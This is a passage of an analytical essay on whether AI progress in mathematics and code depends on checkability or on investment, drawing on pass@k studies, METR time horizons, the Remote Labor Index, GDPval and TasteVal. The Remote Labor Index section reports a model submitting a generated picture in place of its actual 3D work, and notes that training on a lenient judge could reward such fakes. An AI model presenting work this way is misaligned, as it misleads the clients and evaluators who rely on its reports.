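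These experiments mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, short training runs and old public tests. They are a good reason to distrust small gains on such tests, but weak evidence about the size of the lead in late 2026, because Claude can't have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had written. The point about pretraining probably still applies to large models, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model sometimes does.

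The supply of training text depends partly on the domain. A textbook solution usually contains the reasoning a student needs, whereas a finished contract rarely records why the lawyer chose each clause. But the supply also depends on what developers decide to collect. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training on good mathematical text made Llama models substantially better, both before and after reinforcement learning. A company could similarly pay lawyers to write out their reasoning, although it would have to buy far more of this text because mathematicians and programmers have already put theirs online for free.

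### Does RLVR teach anything new?

Pretraining matters even more if RLVR only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for new abilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

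1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| | First problem | Second problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1 attempt | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Trained model, 1 attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Base model, 128 attempts | about 100% | 92% | 96% |
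| Trained model, 128 attempts | about 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for anyone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

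Later experiments found much the same. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that engineers cancelled a longer training run because, with 64 attempts, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained version solved 19.

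Yue and colleagues found that training a model on solutions written by a stronger model can add new abilities. The trained model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. If this holds generally, a developer entering a new field may need good example solutions as well as a verifier.

### What longer training changes

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real learning. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the chance of failing all 256 is about one in 700 trillion. More practice on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it makes the model concentrate on the solutions it already produces most often, and it may lose rarer ones that it needs for other problems. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times. During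 ordinary training, the model learned to solve some of these but stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before.

They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails, so they used a fixed penalty that pushes the model away from each wrong attempt. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests. A refined version of the method solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for GRPO. Three problems is a small difference, and on two larger tests the method did no better than the base model.

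The clearest evidence of new skills comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to reduce long strings of letters to a single letter using fixed rules. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". On hard problems there wasn't room to write out every step, so the model had to find shortcuts that were not in its pretraining text, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

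On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. The shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than single steps after about 12,500, so a short experiment would have missed them. But when the pretraining text contained few chains of reductions, the model never reliably learned shortcuts.

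Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits at four levels of difficulty. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems per level within 16 attempts, whereas the earlier version rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 cases, the trained model also correctly dropped a part of the circuit that was always false, a shortcut that training had never required.

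Results on natural problems are mixed. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that long training runs kept extending what models could solve on some difficult coding tasks, but that gains levelled off on others. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that results may differ partly because researchers measure at different points in training.

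Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the trained model can solve something the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Hardly anything could meet this standard, because a model that gives every token some probability will eventually write any solution by chance. If training raises the success rate from one in a million to one in ten, the ability is new in practice.

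The 2025 results may not apply to the leading models. One of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and they left open whether a larger run would change the outcome. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the best closed models because the companies don't release the base versions. The recent proofs show that these systems can go well beyond the text they learned from, but they don't show how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning.

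If RLVR mostly makes existing skills reliable, an equally good verifier will help more in mathematics, where the base model is stronger, than in a field where it is weak. Mathematics would then lead even if companies spent the same on verifiers in every field. They could still change this by spending more on data in the weaker field.

### Tasks that a model can repeat a thousand times

Models have improved slowly at some tasks that are easy to check. In his interview with Sanderson, Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of using a computer, where anyone can check whether an event is booked or a parcel is on its way. He thinks people overlook a second requirement, "grindability", meaning that a model can attempt the task many times. This resembles Karpathy's conditions that a task be resettable and efficient. Amazon would soon block a developer who ran a thousand attempts at the same checkout,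 and building a copy of every website to practise on takes a lot of work. Patel presents this as an outsider's naive theory, and he has no measurements to support it.

Identical starting points also make it easier to learn from results. If a hundred copies of a model try to add the same feature to the same code, any difference in outcome must come from what they did. When a model makes money trading shares for a day, the cause may be its strategy or the market, and tomorrow's market will be different.

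Solving a mathematics problem takes little information about the outside world. A competition problem fits in a paragraph and includes every relevant fact, whereas advice to a client may depend on what was said in a phone call last week. Sanderson imagines leaving an AI to extend Mathlib unsupervised for ten years, while Lean checks each step. The result might include a lot of useless mathematics, but he can't think of another field where this would be possible.

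Patel adds that code and proofs are modular in a way that prose isn't. An ugly function can still work inside a good program, but a reader sees every sentence of an essay. Sanderson isn't fully convinced, since models have also become better at writing clean code. He suspects the problem is the judges, which can tell a B essay from an A essay but not an A essay from something people would choose to read.

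Developers can remove some of these obstacles by spending money. They can buy copies of websites, and a company can give a model its files and call records. But they can't buy a replay of a day on the stock market in which the other traders respond to a different decision. As Patel points out, the number of attempts matters so much only because models learn little from each one under current training methods. Methods that let models learn from fewer attempts would shrink this advantage of mathematics and code, even if nobody built another verifier.

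### More thinking at the time of use

Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer reasoning. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, and the customer pays for that text every time. In one early comparison he analysed, training improved results somewhat at a fixed answer length, but letting the model use about 30 times as many tokens improved them more. At $15 per million tokens, going from 1,000 tokens to 30,000 would raise the cost of an answer from 1.5 cents to 45 cents.

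Ord then compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1. Using 100 times as much computation to answer questions raised its AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much computation. Results for the later o3 fitted this estimate. One reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning provides little information per attempt. A model may write 30,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, while in pretraining it gets feedback on every token.

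The early gains were still cheap, because reinforcement learning added perhaps 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning spending multiplies the total cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that companies would soon be unable to scale up reinforcement learning so cheaply, and that AI progress would be slower than many people expected.

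His figures come from leading models, so they are more relevant to current systems than experiments on a small Qwen model. However, he had to read them off charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes, and most of the figures concern a single mathematics competition. They also describe the effect of using more computation, while DeepSeek credits better tasks for its recent gains.

R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, which showed that longer reasoning is also partly a product of training. Ord accepts that training made long reasoning useful, so it makes little sense to treat training and longer reasoning as rival causes. Thirteen months after he wrote, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That seems to count against a forecast of slower progress, but it doesn't refute his account of where the gains come from, since much of the work may have been done while the model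 was in use.

Extra reasoning probably helps most where a model can find its own mistakes. In mathematics it can try a second method and compare the answers, and in programming it can run the tests and revise. LEAP's large gains from Lean's error messages fit this. Models can reason for longer in any field, but an extra hour of reasoning about a negotiation won't reveal the lowest price the other side would accept.

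## Have less checkable kinds of work improved more slowly?

Mathematics and code have plenty of training text, attempts that take few resources, and many ways for a model to catch its own mistakes. Other kinds of work should keep improving more slowly if these advantages belong to the domains, but should speed up as money reaches them if the advantages mostly reflect early investment. The useful evidence comes from tests that people have repeated over time, because a field with a low score on one date may still be improving just as fast.

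### How long a task can a model manage?

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

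METR developed the time-horizon measure for software and research tasks, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied it to existing benchmarks from several fields. Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes in early 2025 and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were doubling at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

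Computer use was therefore far behind but not improving more slowly. A field that is 50 times behind needs 5.6 doublings to reach the leaders' current level. If each doubling takes four months, that takes just under two years, which is consistent with METR's estimate of the lag. At Tesla's rate, it would take more than nine years.

This comparison is weak evidence about checkability, because a program can check most computer tasks by looking at the resulting files or settings. OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled. Poor mouse control is a more likely cause of the low performance than difficulty checking the results.

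The investment explanation fits self-driving less well. Car companies have spent heavily on it for years, and a driver taking over is a clear sign of failure. But a car can't attempt the same junction a thousand times in identical traffic, so progress may be slow because of a feature of the domain other than checkability. METR's data came only from drivers' reports about Tesla, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, so the figure may not represent the field.

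In January 2026, METR (2026) still estimated that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. It also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR's regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so we can't tell from it whether other fields have kept pace. Even for software, METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long.

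METR found that models did worse on messier software tasks, such as those where success is hard to measure. Scores also drop substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of using a program. But in the original study, models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This is some evidence against the view that AI progressed faster in mathematics and code because of the domains themselves, although a program could score most of METR's messy tasks too.

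### Asking experienced workers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from more than 6,000 tasks in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, collected about 12,000 realistic examples, and gave each example to 5 of 41 language models. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

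Across all the models, these were some of the success rates:

| Job family | Answers acceptable without edits |
|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% |
| Community and social service | 61.5% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% |
| Management | 56.0% |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% |
| Legal | 49.8% |

Computing jobs ranked near the bottom, below social work. This ranking doesn't compare the fields fairly, because the computing tasks took people 20 hours on average and the social service tasks 11. The change over time is more informative, and newer models improved by broadly similar amounts in most job families. For the best models of each period, the success rate on tasks that take a person about 90 minutes rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

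Those 15 months include o1, R1 and the first large wave of RLVR. If training on mathematics and code had helped only with mathematics and code, AI should have improved faster on computing jobs than on other jobs, but it did not. This counts against a strong version of the intrinsic explanation. It doesn't establish the investment explanation, because the gains could have spread from mathematics and code to other work without new verifiers.

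The test also removed much of what sets programming apart from other work. Every task came with all the necessary information, and the models wrote a single answer of at most 700 words. They couldn't run a program, see it fail and fix it. Nor could the raters wait to see whether a management plan worked. Mertens and colleagues compared how good the answers looked to someone who knows the job, which may hide a difference in how well the answers would have worked.

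### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on finished work instead of short answers. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. Professionals spent about 25 hours on each project on average. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

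When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. By the following summer, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

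Better models don't account for all of the rise. For the summer results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of setup, with a larger budget because its tokens cost more.

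A rise from 6 projects to 99 in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that work without an automatic verifier must improve slowly. But the brief for a typical project contains many checkable requirements. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone, as a 3D model with pictures in rose and yellow gold. The stone's cut is a matter of fact, unlike the ring's elegance. The overall score also combines web apps and data analysis with design and animation, so it alone can't show whether the less checkable fields improved as fast as the others.

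The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with a model judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of about 3.3% for four earlier models. But the judge accepted far too many projects from newer models: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

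Some of the faults were hard to see without professional software. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice. Training on this judge's verdicts might well produce more fake pictures. Unless the AI companies have a much better judge, they probably didn't achieve the rise by training on automatic scores for complete freelance projects. Training on smaller parts of the work, or on code, seems a more likely source.

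### Office work against professional standards

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more conventional professional work, in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, and industry experts grade the models' output. *GDPval* reports that the best models in its first results were approaching the experts in quality, and that performance had been improving roughly linearly.

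GDPval's linear trend and METR's exponential one can describe the same progress. If a model's odds of matching an expert start at one to four and double every six months, its success rate goes from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%, which is close to a straight line. A percentage can't grow exponentially for long because it can't exceed 100. The shape of the GDPval trend therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

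Matching a professional on one assignment may also be easier than doing the professional's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work in November 2026. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This result fits both explanations, because the models may lack something that nobody can specify or something that no developer has yet trained for. A single round of testing also can't show how fast the models are approaching that standard.

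### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of research taste, the ability to pick good problems and good experiments, which seems like a skill no program could score. It covers only the part that concerns experiments. A model works on one of eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training text for a language model. It designs each experiment and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. Each run is limited to 40 hours on one processor.

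The main measure is how efficiently a model uses that processor. If the best human expert on a task needs 20 hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model's efficiency is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and tested 20 models. Efficiency rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5. It doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

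The quality of the final results doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Both figures come from the same runs. Scores probably improve little in the later hours of a run, so a slightly better method can save many hours of computing. The two rates would lead to very different conclusions in a comparison of research taste with another field.

In a further experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn addressed checkability directly. For four of the tasks, they withheld the scoring method and the scores, so the models had to judge their own progress.

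| | With scores | Without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Improvement from the older to the newer model | 8 times | 9.5 times |

Hiding the scores cut efficiency by half or more, but the newer model's advantage stayed about the same. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether checkability affects the rate of improvement or only the level of performance, and it does not support the idea that less checkable work improves more slowly. With only two models and four tasks, the uncertainty is large. The models may also have learned their methods on tasks that did provide scores.

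The test leaves out the less checkable part of research taste, because somebody else had already chosen the problems and the tasks were designed to be easy to score, usually in under ten minutes. Of 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' official submissions did either, so the test may offer little reason to invent anything.

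### The series side by side

The table combines these series with some from earlier in the story. Except for TasteVal, the judging times are rough estimates.

| Kind of work | Who or what judges | Time to judge | First and latest score | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs (SWE-Bench Pro) | Tests | Minutes | 23.3% → 80.3% | 8 months |
| AI experiments (TasteVal), efficiency relative to an expert | Scoring program | Usually under 10 minutes | 0.03 → 2.3 | June 2023 to autumn 2026 |
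| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | Model judge with physicians' criteria | Seconds | 32.0% → 59.8% | GPT-4o to o3 |
| Written work tasks of about 90 minutes | Experienced workers | Minutes | 60% → just over 70% | Spring 2024 to summer 2025 |
| Professional tasks (GDPval) | Industry experts | Up to hours | Roughly linear rise to near expert quality | To autumn 2025 |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | Human evaluators | Up to hours | 2.5% → 41.3% | October 2025 to November 2026 |
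| Forecasting, AI team against professionals | Events | Days to months | −20.03 → −0.26 | Spring 2025 to summer 2026 |
| Fiction | Readers | Minutes to hours | No adequate series | |

The time needed to judge an attempt doesn't obviously predict how fast AI improves. Forecasts take the longest to judge, yet AI matched professional forecasters in little more than a year. However, developers could train on old questions whose outcomes were already known, so the wait to judge new forecasts didn't necessarily slow training.

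Fiction is the most important gap in the evidence, because the intrinsic explanation should be strongest there. A good series would have people judge stories from several generations of models by the same standard, without knowing which model wrote each story, but no available series seems to do this. The professional annotators in Motwani and colleagues' experiment compared one small model before and after training, which doesn't show a trend across generations. The arts category in the study by Mertens and colleagues combines writing with design, entertainment and sport, so its results aren't specific to fiction. Model judges could grade thousands of stories, but a rise in their scores might only mean that newer models write the kind of stories that other models rate highly.

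### Why the rates are hard to compare

Code looks faster than freelance work when progress is measured in percentage points, but slower when it is measured by doubling time. SWE-Bench Pro scores rose by about 7 percentage points a month, and Remote Labor Index scores, which measure freelance work, rose by about 3. But the Remote Labor Index score doubled every 3.2 months on average, compared with every 4.5 months for SWE-Bench Pro. Low scores have more room to double, since a score of 2.5% can double many times before it reaches 100%, while a score of 80% can't double even once.

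Time horizons put every field on one scale, but their growth depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The slope in the data on written work is about a quarter as steep as in METR's software data. Suppose success at a given length rises from 60% to 70% in 15 months. With the gentle slope, the length at which a model succeeds 60% of the time grows 43-fold, a doubling every 2.8 months. With the steep slope, it grows only 2.6-fold, a doubling every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months but, for this reason, prefer to measure progress by the success rate. Time horizons can't be used at all on the Remote Labor Index, because success there doesn't fall as projects get longer.

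Faulty tasks, like those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, can also lower the highest score a model can legitimately reach, so scores there may soon level off while real coding ability keeps rising. FrontierCode 2.0 leaves more room for improvement, but it is too new to have a long series of results. In mathematics, progress has gone beyond ordinary tests to open problems, and djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed as resolved within six months. Law and fiction have no equivalent list of open problems whose solutions everyone would recognise.

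### Only gradable work gets a score

The hardest problem is selection, because the table leaves out work that nobody can judge. To measure progress in a field, somebody has to define a task, decide what counts as success and find a judge who can apply that standard repeatedly, so a field with a benchmark is already partly checkable. The Remote Labor Index, for example, needed a written brief, the client's files and a professional's finished work for each of its 240 projects.

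Benchmark builders narrow the range of tasks further. METR notes that they nearly always choose tasks that are cheap to run and score, which are also easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It also says they mostly pick tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. Both habits favour work that is about to improve. If AI were hardly getting better at writing novels or planning corporate strategy, few people would have built a benchmark that could show it.

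Even tests of subjective judgement tend to keep the more checkable cases. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic deliberately looked for pairs on which people agree, and estimates that researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. This is sensible because a model can't usefully be right about a pair that divides the experts evenly, but the intrinsic explanation predicts the least progress on those divisive pairs.

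The evidence against slower progress comes from work that people can judge fairly consistently, such as office tasks and architectural drawings. Several such fields have improved quickly without exact verifiers, which favors the investment explanation over the intrinsic one. The intrinsic explanation could still be right about work whose quality people dispute or discover only after many years.

AI companies rarely disclose what they trained on, so the cause of progress is often unclear even when the progress itself is clear. For example, outsiders can't tell from the 41.3% result on the Remote Labor Index whether Anthropic bought thousands of design and animation tasks before it released Fable 5.2. If it did, the rise on the index would be a success for investment in new environments. If it bought none, the rise would have come from skills that models learned elsewhere, perhaps largely from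 code, and would be little evidence of what a new verifier can achieve.
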